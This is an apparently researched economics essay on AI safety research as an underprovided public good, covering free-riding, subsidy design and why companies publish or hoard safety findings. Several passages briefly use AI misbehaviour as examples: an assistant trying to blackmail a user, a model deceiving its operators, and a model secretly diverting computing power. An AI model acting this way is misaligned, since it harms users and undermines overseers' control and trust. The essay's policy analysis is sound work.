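# AI safety research as an underprovided public good, and proposals to subsidise it

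## Public goods, spillovers and the kinds of AI safety research

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, to make them harder to misuse, or to find out whether they have dangerous abilities. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models, do much of this research. Universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes do it too. Some of what they learn helps people who paid nothing towards it, including rival companies and members of the public who use no AI products.

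Economists have argued since the 1950s that private markets supply too little of any public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to AI. They argue that no single company can capture all the benefits of safety, but each pays for its safety measures out of its own earnings. If they are right, there is a case for a subsidy from governments, foundations or the industry acting together. The strength of that case depends on the kind of safety research, since some of it earns back its cost. Public economics provides the terms for distinguishing these cases.

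### Two tests and four kinds of good

A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its supplier can keep out people who do not pay. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of good, and a public good is the kind that is neither rivalrous nor excludable.

| | Supplier can keep non-payers out | Keeping non-payers out is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea |
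| **One person's use leaves no less for others** | Club good: a subscription television channel | Public good: street lighting |

Paul Samuelson founded the modern theory of public goods in a 1954 paper, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009). He defined them by shared use alone, and Richard Musgrave later added the test of whether people can be excluded. James Buchanan, who worked out the theory of club goods in the 1960s, called the pure definition "highly restrictive" in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*. Few things pass both tests perfectly, so it makes sense to treat being a public good as a matter of degree.

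Samuelson asked how much of a public good a society should pay for. With bread the market finds the answer: buyers stop when one more loaf is worth less to them than its price, and since nobody else eats that loaf, nobody else's valuation matters. A street lamp serves every household on the street at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. The rule that follows is to keep adding units until everyone's marginal benefits, added together, equal the marginal cost:

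$$MB_1 + MB_2 + \dots + MB_n = MC$$

Here $MB_i$ is what one more unit is worth to person $i$, $n$ is the number of people who benefit, and $MC$ is the cost of that unit. Suppose a street has twenty households and each lamp costs £300 a year. If the first lamp is worth £40 a year to each household, its total value is £800 and the street should have it. If a second lamp is worth £15 to each, its total value equals its £300 cost, and the street should stop at two. Yet no household would buy even the first lamp on its own, because it would pay £300 for something worth £40 to it.

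Asking the neighbours to contribute may not work either, because each household does best if the others pay and it enjoys the light anyway. This is called free-riding. Samuelson pointed out that it gives people a reason to understate how much they want the good. For safety research, his rule requires adding up the valuations of rival developers, their customers and bystanders in every country. Nobody can collect those valuations, so a funder can use the rule as a target but cannot calculate from it how much to spend.

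### Spillovers and the captured share

A spillover, or positive externality, is a benefit from someone's spending that goes to others who did not pay for it. Spillovers are common in industrial research because firms copy each other's improvements to products and processes, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) describes. According to an analysis for NIST, the US standards agency, a firm weighs a project's cost against the profit it expects for itself and ignores the gains to others, so the return to society will generally exceed the return to the firm.

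The captured share is the fraction of a project's total benefit that returns to whoever paid for it. (Economists speak of "appropriability" for much the same idea.) Suppose a project costs $C$, has a total benefit $B$, and returns a share $s$ of that benefit to its funder. Society gains from the project whenever $B > C$, but a company that cares only about profit will go ahead only if $sB > C$. The projects that go missing are those where

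$$sB < C < B$$

A project can have a large spillover and still fall outside this range. A company that keeps a tenth of the benefit will still pay for work whose total benefit is twenty times its cost, and a grant for that work might do little more than replace the company's own money.

Spillovers can also encourage research. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal pointed out that a firm needs its own research staff to understand and use what its competitors discover, so more outside knowledge can raise the return on in-house research. This weakens the prediction that shared findings always reduce research spending, but the gap between $sB$ and $B$ remains for whoever makes the discovery.

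### Why Nelson and Arrow expected too little basic research

Two economists who worked on research policy around the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave the argument its classic form. One of them, Richard Nelson, argued in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) that basic research often makes possible a wide range of later inventions that are hard to predict. A firm with a narrow line of products will have no use for most of them, so it has little reason to pay for the science.

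Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives a more general account. It describes research as producing information and gives three reasons why a competitive market would underfund research.

Risk is the most obvious reason firms underinvest in research. Nobody can predict the result of research from what goes into it, and a firm cannot insure itself against failure, because a policy that paid out for failed projects would weaken its incentive to succeed. Large companies reduce this risk by running many small projects at once.

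Information is also hard to own. Anyone who buys it can reproduce it at little cost and sell it on, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Even when a firm tries to keep a finding to itself, its products reveal some of it and employees take it to their next job. Employees' moves are hard to prevent in AI because, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, noncompete clauses are unenforceable in California, where key parts of the industry's workforce are.

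Arrow's remaining reason is increasing returns in use. A finding costs the same to produce whether one factory applies it or a thousand do. Once it exists, the best price for society is the cost of passing it on, which is close to nothing. Nobody can recover the cost of the research at that price. Patents and secrecy let a firm keep more of a finding's value only by restricting its use, so in Arrow's account the finding is underused to the extent that the firm succeeds.

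These problems are worst for basic research. Arrow imagines an inventor who discovers that a certain metal withstands great heat, which encourages another inventor to test chemically related metals. In principle, the second inventor owes something to the first, and so does everyone who profits from the second inventor's results, but no patent system could keep track of such debts. Findings that are useful only as a starting point for more research are therefore the least likely to earn back their cost.

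Arrow also found a shortfall that remains even when copying is impossible. Suppose an invention lowers the cost of making a product from $c$ to $c'$, and the inventor licenses it to a competitive industry for a royalty on each unit. The price cannot rise above $c$, because manufacturers can always return to the old method. If the saving is moderate, the inventor charges a royalty of $c - c'$, which keeps the price at $c$ and gives the inventor the whole gain. If the saving is very large, the inventor earns more by letting the price fall below $c$, so customers keep part of the gain. Arrow tentatively inferred a bias against major inventions.

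In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stands by most of his earlier paper but admits he was wrong to assume that nobody could patent a scientific finding. By then, patent offices had granted patents on purified proteins and on antibodies useful mainly for further research. He thinks such patents slow progress. He also came to dislike explaining universities as a remedy for market failure, because market failure reveals little about how universities work or what their researchers want.

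AI companies' motives may also not be purely commercial. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. But they left values out of their analysis, on the grounds that it is unclear how values affect research choices and that companies may become more profit-driven as the money at stake grows.

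### Sorting safety research by the same tests

Not all AI safety research is basic research in Nelson and Arrow's sense. Trout describes much of it as marginal improvement of established techniques. Other work is exploratory, such as the search for AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees, or for ways to get useful work out of an AI that its operators do not trust. Trout strongly suspects that spillovers and high upfront costs hold back the exploratory work, but he infers this from the character of the work and does not measure the loss. Safety research can be sorted more finely by the two tests and the captured share, as four typical products illustrate.

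| Product of safety research | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published training method | No | Not after publication | Public |
| Open testing tool | No | Yes, but the owner chooses not to | Public by choice |
| In-house filter for one product | Not the code; the computing that runs it, yes | Yes | Private in practice |
| Confidential list of weaknesses shared among a few firms | Not among members | Yes | Club |

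The best-known published method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and training then shifts the model towards answers they would rate as helpful. Since Paul Christiano and colleagues described the method in 2017, any developer has been free to use it and nobody can withdraw it, so it passes both tests for a public good. Yet companies have refined it extensively at their own expense. Delaney and colleagues explain that a technique that began as safety work also made AI systems more useful to customers. Companies therefore captured enough of the benefit to justify the spending.

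An open testing tool, such as free software that scores a model on dangerous tasks, becomes a public good only when its maker releases it, since the maker could have charged for it or kept it private. Blomquist and colleagues note that such a tool, unlike clean air, needs upkeep. It also helps competitors as much as its maker, and measuring a danger does not in itself make a product more attractive. Blomquist and colleagues count testing protocols and monitoring tools among the safety work that can be separated from making AI more capable. Reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems are harder to separate. The work a company can give away with the least worry about helping its rivals therefore often seems to be the work that earns it least.

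A filter that blocks harmful requests to one company's chatbot would in theory be a club good with a single member, since other companies could use the code without making it less useful to its owner. In practice, engineers fit the filter to one product and its rules, and most of its value stays there. Because customers notice when a chatbot insults them or invents facts, Trout expects competition to produce considerable investment in preventing frequent accidents of this kind. Trout expects much less investment in preventing rare catastrophes, where the effort gives no dependable advantage. A subsidy for ordinary product filters would mostly pay companies for what they already do.

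The confidential list is harder to classify. If several developers exchange descriptions of prompts that defeat their safeguards, each can use the whole list without using it up, and outsiders see none of it, so it is a club good. But excluding outsiders can also prevent misuse, as well as protect revenue. Delaney and colleagues point out that some research on resisting attacks is safer unpublished, because adversaries could learn from it how to defeat the defences. A reader with bad intentions reduces the list's value for everyone else, which is a kind of rivalry that the standard definition leaves out. Making such findings fully public could therefore do harm, even though wide sharing is the usual remedy for underused knowledge.

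Sorting safety research by type also gives a rough guide to where outside money might matter. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues considered how reputation, regulation and usefulness would influence what companies study. They identified three neglected areas where they expected little change: safety by design, the interaction of many AI systems, and the deliberate creation of small misbehaving models to test remedies on. Research in any area uses up private goods. Blomquist and colleagues classify computing power, funding and specialised talent as rivalrous and excludable, so even findings that cost nothing to share are expensive to produce.

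### The knowledge, its use, and the safety that results

A safety method can be public and still cost money to use. The RLHF paper is free, but a developer applying the method must hire people to judge answers and pay for the computing used in the extra training. Delaney and colleagues warn that collecting enough human feedback for advanced systems might become prohibitively expensive. Each firm must pay these costs again for its own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. A subsidy can therefore produce an excellent public method that competing companies do not use.

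Blomquist and colleagues distinguish ways in which individual efforts add up to a global good, and two of them fit this divide well. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves correctly is a "single best-shot" good, because one success anywhere is enough if others can access it. Protection against a dangerous AI system is closer to a "weakest link" good, because the least careful developer can endanger everyone. Concentrating money on one strong research team suits the search for a breakthrough but does much less to address the risk from a careless developer.

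Safer systems create spillovers separate from those of safety research. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a vehicle whose failure injures pedestrians and other drivers as well as its occupants. Better brakes would protect pedestrians even if the manufacturer kept the design secret, and competitors could benefit from a published design that the manufacturer never built.

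A manufacturer can therefore capture a different share of each benefit, and the remedies differ too. Making the manufacturer pay for injuries to pedestrians gives it a reason to fit the brakes but not to share the design, while a research grant that requires publication does the reverse.

Many discussions do not distinguish the benefit of safety to customers from its benefit to bystanders. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, a 2023 proposal for public control of training data, treats the safety of AI systems as a public good. It infers that developers have an incentive to free-ride by waiting for others to collect data that make models safer, though it says this depends on how much product safety influences customers. Someone who pays for a more reliable assistant gets a private benefit that the seller can charge for, but nobody can charge for the harm that bystanders are spared. The *International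 AI Safety Report 2026* cites the victims of non-consensual AI-generated sexual imagery, and adds that companies have less reason to act when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Other AI companies are among the bystanders that one company's accident could harm. Trout compares their position with that of American nuclear operators after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when one plant's failure damaged the whole industry's reputation. A shared reputation encourages free-riding, since a careless firm benefits from the good name that careful ones maintain.

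Spillovers also run along the supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may invest too little, because it captures only part of the value its safety work creates further down the chain. This shortfall can arise even if no one publishes or copies a finding.

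## Why competing companies together fund too little safety research

Competing companies can all gain from the same safety research and still leave most of it undone. Each weighs the cost against its own gain alone and relies on the others' spending. Together, these habits can push spending below the level that would be best for everyone.

### Five firms and one research budget

Suppose, as a fictional example, that spending $X$ million dollars on some kind of safety research gives society a benefit worth $1000 \ln X$ million dollars. Every doubling of the budget then adds the same benefit, about 693 million dollars, so each extra dollar still adds some benefit, but less than the one before. Five developers could pay for the work, and all of them can use the findings. Each captures 4% of the benefit, so together they capture 20%, and customers, other companies and the public receive the other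 80%. All the sums below are in millions of dollars.

When total spending is $X$, one more million adds a benefit of $1000/X$. More spending is worthwhile for society until that falls to 1:

$$\frac{1000}{X} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad X = 1000$$

A single firm receives only 4% of the extra benefit, so it stops much sooner:

$$\frac{40}{X} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad X = 40$$

$X$ is still the total spent on safety research, whoever paid for it. If each of the five firms spends 8, the total is 40, and a firm that spent 1 more would get back only about 0.99. No firm therefore gains by spending more, and their total is a twenty-fifth of the socially optimal amount.

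If the firms signed a contract to spend as one, they would count the full 20% of the benefit that goes to them and stop when $200/X = 1$, at a total of 200. Each would pay 40 instead of 8, and its gain after costs would rise from about 140 to about 172. But if the other four had paid in 160, a firm could gain 203 instead of 172 by paying nothing, so the contract would have to be binding. Even then, the total would be only a fifth of the 1,000 that would be best for society as a whole, because the firms have no reason to count the 80% of the benefit that goes to outsiders.

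The example makes the firms look more cooperative than they might be, because it gives them equal shares of the benefit. If one firm instead captured 8% and the other four 3% each, the large firm would keep funding research until the total reached 80, and the others would pay nothing. Total research would double, although the industry's combined share of the benefit would be unchanged. A large company with much to lose may therefore pay for research that many small ones would not.

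### What an outside grant adds

If a foundation gives 30 to the same research, the firms still want a total of 40, so they cut their own spending from 40 to 10 and the total doesn't change. Any grant below 40 only replaces the firms' money. With a grant of 100, the firms stop spending their 40 and the total rises by 60.

A matching subsidy works differently because it lowers the price of each extra unit of research. If the funder covers a fraction $m$ of the cost, a firm pays $1 - m$ for each unit and stops when

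$$\frac{40}{X} = 1 - m$$

To reach 1,000, the funder has to cover 96% of the cost. In general, the right subsidy rate is one minus the share of the benefit that the paying firm captures.

| Arrangement | Firms pay | Funder pays | Total research | Society's benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms act alone | 40 | 0 | 40 | 3,649 |
| Grant of 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 3,649 |
| Subsidy covering 50% of cost | 40 | 40 | 80 | 4,302 |
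| Grant of 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 4,505 |
| Binding pool of the five firms | 200 | 0 | 200 | 5,098 |
| Subsidy covering 96% of cost | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 5,908 |

Spending 40 million on matching doubles the amount of research, while a grant of the same size leaves the total unchanged. This result depends partly on the assumption that benefits grow logarithmically with research, which keeps the firms' own spending at 40 million whatever the subsidy rate. If the benefits of additional research diminished faster, firms would use some of the subsidy to cut their own spending. A subsidy rate as high as 96%, whether in cash or free computing time, would also tempt companies to relabel ordinary product work as safety research.

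The table also shows that the loss to society is proportionally smaller than the gap in spending. Firms acting alone spend 4% of the ideal amount but deliver about 62% of the best attainable net benefit, because the first projects funded are the most valuable. The loss could be much larger or smaller with a different benefit curve.

### The neutrality theorem

In 1983 Warr proved a general version of the grant result. Moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total supply of a public good unchanged, as long as nobody loses more income than they were contributing. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended the proof in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986).

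To see why, suppose Anna and Ben both give to a public good and a tax moves ten pounds from Anna to Ben. If Anna gives ten pounds less and Ben gives ten pounds more, Anna's income is ten pounds lower but other people's gifts to the good are ten pounds higher. Her income plus everyone else's gifts comes to the same sum as before, so she has the same choices and picks the same outcome. The same is true of Ben.

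Taxes that pay for the public good have the same effect. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the surprises of the 1986 paper that lump-sum taxes on givers completely crowd out their gifts. In the five-firm example, if a government took 5 from each firm and spent the 25 on the same research, each firm would cut its own budget from 8 to 3, and the total would stay at 40.

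Money from outside need not have such a stark effect. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* work out how much a lone contributor cuts its gift $g$ when a government adds $G$ and charges that contributor a share $\tau$ of the bill:

$$\frac{dg}{dG} = -\frac{\tau v'' + w''}{v'' + w''}$$

The term $v''$ describes how quickly extra private spending loses its value to the contributor, and $w''$ does the same for the public good. If the contributor pays for the whole grant ($\tau = 1$), the answer is $-1$, so the grant fully replaces the contributor's own giving. If outsiders pay ($\tau = 0$), a household usually spends some of what it saves on itself and keeps giving the rest, so the grant adds something. But the answer is again $-1$ when $v'' = 0$, meaning that an extra pound is worth the same to the contributor however much it already has. This is true of a company that cares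 only about profit, which is why a foundation's grant achieved nothing in the example. A start-up short of cash may behave more like the household.

The theorem also fails when the policy changes who contributes. A tax on people who were giving nothing cannot lead them to cut their gifts. In their review *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) describe a case where only one of three people gives. If each of the others hands that person a dollar, the giver's contribution rises, and all three can end up better off. For AI safety, the important case is research that no company funds. A grant for it adds its full amount because there is no company money to displace, whereas the five firms would withdraw up to 40 from a topic they already funded.

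Price changes can also break the neutrality result. The original model had a single private good, so a government's purchases could not make anything more expensive. Faias and colleagues report work by Villanacci and Zenginobuz showing that with many private goods, tax-funded purchases for a public good can change relative prices and so change what everyone does. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* adds that neutrality fails if contributors anticipate their own effect on prices. Safety research uses scarce researchers and computing power, so a large grant programme could bid up the pay of people companies also want to hire. Some of the money would then go to higher salaries instead of more research.

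People also give for reasons other than raising the total amount given. Andreoni's 1989 "warm glow" model assumes that donors get satisfaction from the act of giving, which they don't get from someone else's grant. According to *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, complete crowding out requires "pure altruists" who care only about results, so it doesn't happen if donors also care about image or pride. A company that funds safety research to impress regulators or recruits is in a similar position, because government grants don't improve its reputation.

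Contributors can also reduce underfunding by subsidising each other's giving. Faias and colleagues cite a proof by Varian that two contributors both gain from doing this. Each of the five firms could promise to add one million for every million that any of the others spends. A firm's first million would then buy five million of research, and the total would reach 200 million, the same as under the pool. The firms would have to trust or enforce these promises, just as they would have to enforce the pool.

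### Sum, best shot and weakest link

Everything so far assumes that only the companies' total contribution matters. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) compared this case with best shot, where only the largest single contribution counts, and weakest link, where only the smallest does. He found that the shortage of a public good tends to be worse under best shot, and much milder under weakest link, than when only the total matters.

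Suppose first that only the best-funded of the five firms' laboratories can make the discovery. One firm would spend 40 and the other four nothing. The firm that spent the money would have a net gain of about 108, and each of the others would gain 148, so each firm would rather wait for another to fund the research. If two firms stopped waiting at the same time, one of their budgets would be wasted.

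Suppose instead that the research has already succeeded and each firm must spend money to apply it, with everyone's safety depending on the firm that spends least. A firm gains nothing by spending more than the lowest spender. If it spends less than the others, it lowers its own safety as well as theirs, so it has no reason to cut back unless the common level is above 40. The five firms would also choose 40 each if they decided together, so they no longer free-ride on one another. They can still get stuck at a lower level if each expects the others to spend little, and they still ignore the public, for whom the best level would be 200 each.

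*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer) found that when participants contributed one after another, free-riding was least under weakest link and greatest under best shot, as theory predicts.

Discovering a safety method only loosely resembles a best-shot public good, whose benefit depends on the largest single contribution, because nobody knows in advance which team will succeed and several attempts raise the odds. The resemblance is still a reason not to divide a research budget into small, equal grants for every company. A funder should also expect to pay nearly the whole cost of the projects it backs, because no company gains much by going first.

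Applying a safety method at every company resembles a weakest-link problem, in which protection depends on the company that does least, so the subsidy should go to that company. Suppose one of the five firms captured only 1% of the benefit. It would spend 10 on protection, and the other four would have no reason to spend more, so subsidising them would change nothing. Covering 75% of the laggard's cost would raise its spending to 40, and the others would follow without a subsidy. However, a laggard may refuse the money, or take it and do the work badly. The obvious alternative is compulsory minimum standards, whose effect depends on how companies adjust to them.

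### A model provider and its customers

Tsoy models that adjustment for a language-model provider and its business customers. Suppose several competing travel agencies use the same provider's model to run their customer chatbots. If a chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency would be fined or lose reputation, but the provider would suffer no direct loss. Both the provider and the agencies can make such mistakes rarer by collecting more data for safety training.

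Events in the model follow a fixed order. The provider decides how much safety data to collect. Each agency bargains with it over a fee for access, then adds safety data of its own, and finally competes for customers by choosing how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $k$ is the agency's own safety data and $n$ the provider's. The constant $a$ is the cost with perfect training, $b$ sets how expensive imperfect training is, and $\beta$ sets how quickly more data reduces mistakes. Because the provider's data is general, it transfers imperfectly to any one agency, and $\rho$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well. If $\rho$ is one half, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 of the agency's own.

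A provider earns its return on safety work through the fee. A safer model makes the deal more valuable to the agency, and the two sides split that value according to their bargaining power. With flat subscription fees, a provider with half the bargaining power recovers half of what its safety work is worth to each customer. Every agency benefits from the same data, so the return grows with the number of customers, but the provider still receives less than the full value and may underinvest. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they bargain separately, and only after the provider has spent its money. Charging per token, the unit of text by which providers often bill, makes the problem worse because it raises the agencies' costs on each sale and lowers the provider's profits.

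Each agency, by contrast, spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. When one agency's chatbot becomes safer, its costs fall and it wins customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain to the agency but not to the industry as a whole. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five agencies selling moderately similar services, an agency's profit is about 2.3 times as sensitive to its own costs as the industry's total profit is. If the services are similar enough, each agency also spends more than would maximise "market welfare", which is industry profit plus the value that customers get from the services.

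That measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Including that harm does not settle whether the agencies spend too much, because better safety training makes each conversation less risky but also cuts costs and increases sales, so more conversations take place. The calculation would still omit harm to bystanders.

Each additional agency lowers every agency's profits, so each spends less on safety, but it also gives the provider another customer, so the provider spends more. As a result, total safety investment falls as the first few competitors enter and rises once there are many. By then, the provider may be the only one investing in safety.

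A form of crowding out also occurs here. While the agencies still collect their own data, they cut back by exactly as much as the provider's data helps them, so the final level of safety does not change. At that stage, subsidising the agencies raises safety but subsidising the provider does not. Once the provider has done so much that the agencies have stopped collecting data, only subsidising the provider raises safety.

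Minimum safety rules work reasonably well in Tsoy's model. A rule for the finished chatbot has no effect if it requires less safety than the agencies already deliver. If it requires more, the agencies make up the difference, and the provider never responds by investing less. A rule for the provider's own AI model cannot lower the final level of safety either, although the agencies may cut back enough to cancel its benefit. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak rules could make AI less safe, but that model had only one customer firm and left out bargaining and competition. Very strict rules reduce profits in Tsoy's model, so agencies may decline to use AI and the provider may leave the market.

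Shifting existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes less than one might expect, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. If the agencies use free open-weight models instead, whose trained parameters anyone can download, they lose the benefit of the provider's safety work, and the final level of safety is generally lower.

These results are theoretical and use no data on real companies. Tsoy assumes identical agencies, perfect enforcement and an AI model that is useful, but not so useful that one agency can drive out the rest. Tsoy's analysis also excludes catastrophic risk and deals with frequent, low-impact errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. Its "safety investment" means collecting training data for a product, which is closer to applying a known method than to discovering a new one. The overinvestment it finds among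 the agencies therefore gives little reason to expect enough research on rare disasters.

### Racing for first place

Rivalry among the companies that develop the models can further lower the share of the benefit from safety research that each one captures. Money a company spends on safety can't be spent on speed, and a safety finding it publishes may help a competitor catch up. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken a company's incentive to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in 2026 that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This fits the earlier case in which one company with a large stake paid for more research than five equal ones.

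Danger can also restrain a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance when a disaster would hurt both. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. A slower pace is harder to sustain if they can hide how capable their systems are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and uses a calibrated model to try to measure how much of it comes from the contest, from impatience, and from the danger each company imposes on others. The estimates depend on the assumptions in the calibration, since nobody has observed such a race to its end.

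### Evidence from research in general

Economists have better data on research and development as a whole. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) studied 1,985 American companies using data up to 2015. They had to separate two opposing effects. A company's research gives useful knowledge to others working on similar technology, but it also takes sales from companies in the same market. If the loss of sales were larger, firms might do too much research, as in an arms race.

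They distinguished the two effects by comparing companies' patents and sales. Companies that patent in the same fields are close in technology, and companies that sell in the same industries are close in the market. Some companies are close in one respect but not the other, which allows the researchers to estimate each effect separately. A boom in some technology might raise both research and productivity and look like a spillover. To guard against this, they used differences in state and federal tax credits, which change what research costs a company for reasons that have little to do with such booms.

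The knowledge effect was clearly larger. They estimated that an extra dollar of research earned a return of 58% for society and 14% for the company that paid for it, a ratio of about four to one. An earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reported that the ratio had risen from three to four. If the company's share stayed at roughly a quarter as spending grew, the rule from the five-firm example would put the ideal subsidy at about three-quarters of the cost. The economists call their welfare analysis rough, and the company's 14% includes profits taken from rivals.

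In the five-firm example, a firm can spend a million less for every million a rival spends. But there is some evidence that companies do more research when others do more. If they do, free-riding is weaker than the example suggests, and a subsidy to one company may encourage others to do more research too.

These averages may be a poor guide to AI safety. The sample contains only companies that had applied for patents, and its data end before the current AI industry formed. A company could capture much less than a quarter of the value of safety research that protects bystanders, and a larger share if the research also makes its chatbot more useful.

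### How much direct evidence there is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which synthesises the work of over 100 experts, lists market failure as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk. The others are gaps in scientific understanding, information that only developers have, and weak coordination between institutions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to invest in research that would reduce potential harms, because many of those harms fall on third parties.

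Bengio and colleagues write that governments, like companies, may have to choose between speed and safety when they regard AI as a strategic asset. Liability law could make developers pay for the harms their systems cause, but harms are hard to trace to a particular design decision, and responsibility is spread among developers, application builders and users. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on whether those measures work in the long term. Their discussion of market failure includes no estimate of how much research is missing.

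The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) more bluntly described the evidence as scarce, and relied on economic theory for the claim that companies underinvest in reducing risk. It also drew on other industries. Markets with high fixed costs, low costs per extra customer and network effects tend to produce too little safety, and AI has the same cost structure. The report also cited the early days of commercial aviation, when airlines with thin margins sometimes cut corners to keep fares low. But it noted that releasing a risky model could damage a company's reputation, which might give it a stronger long-run reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests.

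Individual cases are only suggestive. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that AI start-ups are under pressure to survive as well as to win, and that their managers tend to put revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. He notes that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which he describes as its only team devoted to controlling future superhuman systems. This is some evidence of the company's priorities, but it does not show that total spending on safety fell, because OpenAI could have moved the researchers and their projects elsewhere.

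## Which safety findings companies publish, sell or keep to themselves

The case for a subsidy assumes that companies share their safety findings and earn little from them. This is true of only some findings, because a company decides separately whether to fund research and whether to publish the result.

Suppose a project costs $C$, and the company would gain $K$ by keeping the finding secret or $P$ by publishing it. A company that cares only about profit does the research if either $K$ or $P$ exceeds $C$. Once it has the finding, it publishes if $P$ exceeds $K$.

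### Why a company might give findings away

When customers cannot tell whose model is safer, a company can protect its own sales by publishing safety methods that its rivals can use. Customers can compare how well two chatbots do a task within minutes, but serious safety failures are too rare for a short trial to show which company is better at preventing them. A customer whose AI assistant tried to blackmail them might give up on AI assistants altogether, and careful companies would then lose business along with the careless one.

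Suppose a project costs 10 million dollars. The finding would earn the company 4 million if kept secret and 6 million if published, because rivals would then have fewer accidents too. A company that already had the finding would publish it, but no company would pay 10 million to get it. On this argument, companies would share their findings openly but spend too little on research, so a long list of published safety papers does not show that they spend enough.

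Philosophers of science have found another reason why rival laboratories might share. Suppose laboratory A would need two years on average to make a discovery and laboratory B four, each with a constant chance of success at every moment. A has a two-in-three chance of making the discovery first. If sharing makes both twice as fast, A's chance is still two in three, and the discovery comes sooner. But if sharing speeds up only B, so that it also needs two years, A's chance falls to a half. A safety finding that does nothing to make models more capable doesn't change the odds, so a company can share it without falling behind. A finding that also makes models more capable is riskier to share, especially for a company that believes it is ahead.

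The main objection is that customers can see the results of much safety work. A chatbot that wrongly refuses a harmless request is as useless to the person asking as one that cannot do the task, and a rival can easily show that its own model answers. Work on refusals therefore brings in customers, so a company may prefer to keep its findings to itself. The objection is weaker for research on rare or hidden failures, such as a model deceiving its operators.

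### Safety hoarding

Companies may also keep safety findings private for commercial advantage. A 2025 blog post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives for it.

One is reputation, because business customers want reliable products and a company that seems to be the only safe choice can win them. A commenter on the post replied that such customers care about failures in their own business but not about catastrophes, because each customer bears only a tiny part of a risk shared by all of humanity. The author answered that the two concerns overlap, since a model that secretly diverted computing power to its own purposes would cost the customer money and also be a warning of worse to come.

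The prospect of stricter regulation gives a company a reason to delay publishing its safety findings. If governments tighten the rules, a company that can already comply will gain customers while its rivals catch up, but only if the rivals lack its methods. A company might also hold a finding until the public cares more about AI safety and would give it more credit, though another laboratory may publish the same result first.

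Companies may also withhold a finding to avoid bad publicity, even if the finding is worth nothing to them. A paper that describes a danger without a solution may alarm customers. A paper that describes a safeguard too expensive for the company to use can lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. In both cases $K$ may be close to zero while $P$ is negative, so the finding stays private although nobody profits from the secrecy. In the second case, a subsidy for part of the cost of using the safeguard might be enough to get the company to publish.

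According to the post, more innocent reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. Writing a good paper takes time that researchers could spend on the next model. Many useful improvements are small pieces of engineering that no journal would want. Some findings would help people defeat a model's safeguards. Others would help rivals build more capable models, so a company has both public-spirited and selfish reasons to keep them secret. Some researchers also worry that AI systems trained on papers about misbehaving AI may learn to misbehave.

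When a company withholds a safety finding, outsiders see only that no paper appears, whatever the reason. One clue to the reason is whether the company tells anyone in confidence. A company that fears misuse can still warn its rivals or a government testing body, while a company that is protecting a lead has no reason to tell its rivals. Rivals do share information when their interests coincide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Frontier Model Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models.

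Secrecy does harm whatever the motive. Companies repeat each other's research, and a new model may lack a safeguard that a competitor has already worked out. Outside researchers have to guess what companies are working on, and may neglect an obvious topic because they assume a company is already studying it. But a company that cannot copy others' methods has to hire its own safety researchers, who may then understand the methods better.

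### What the leading companies do

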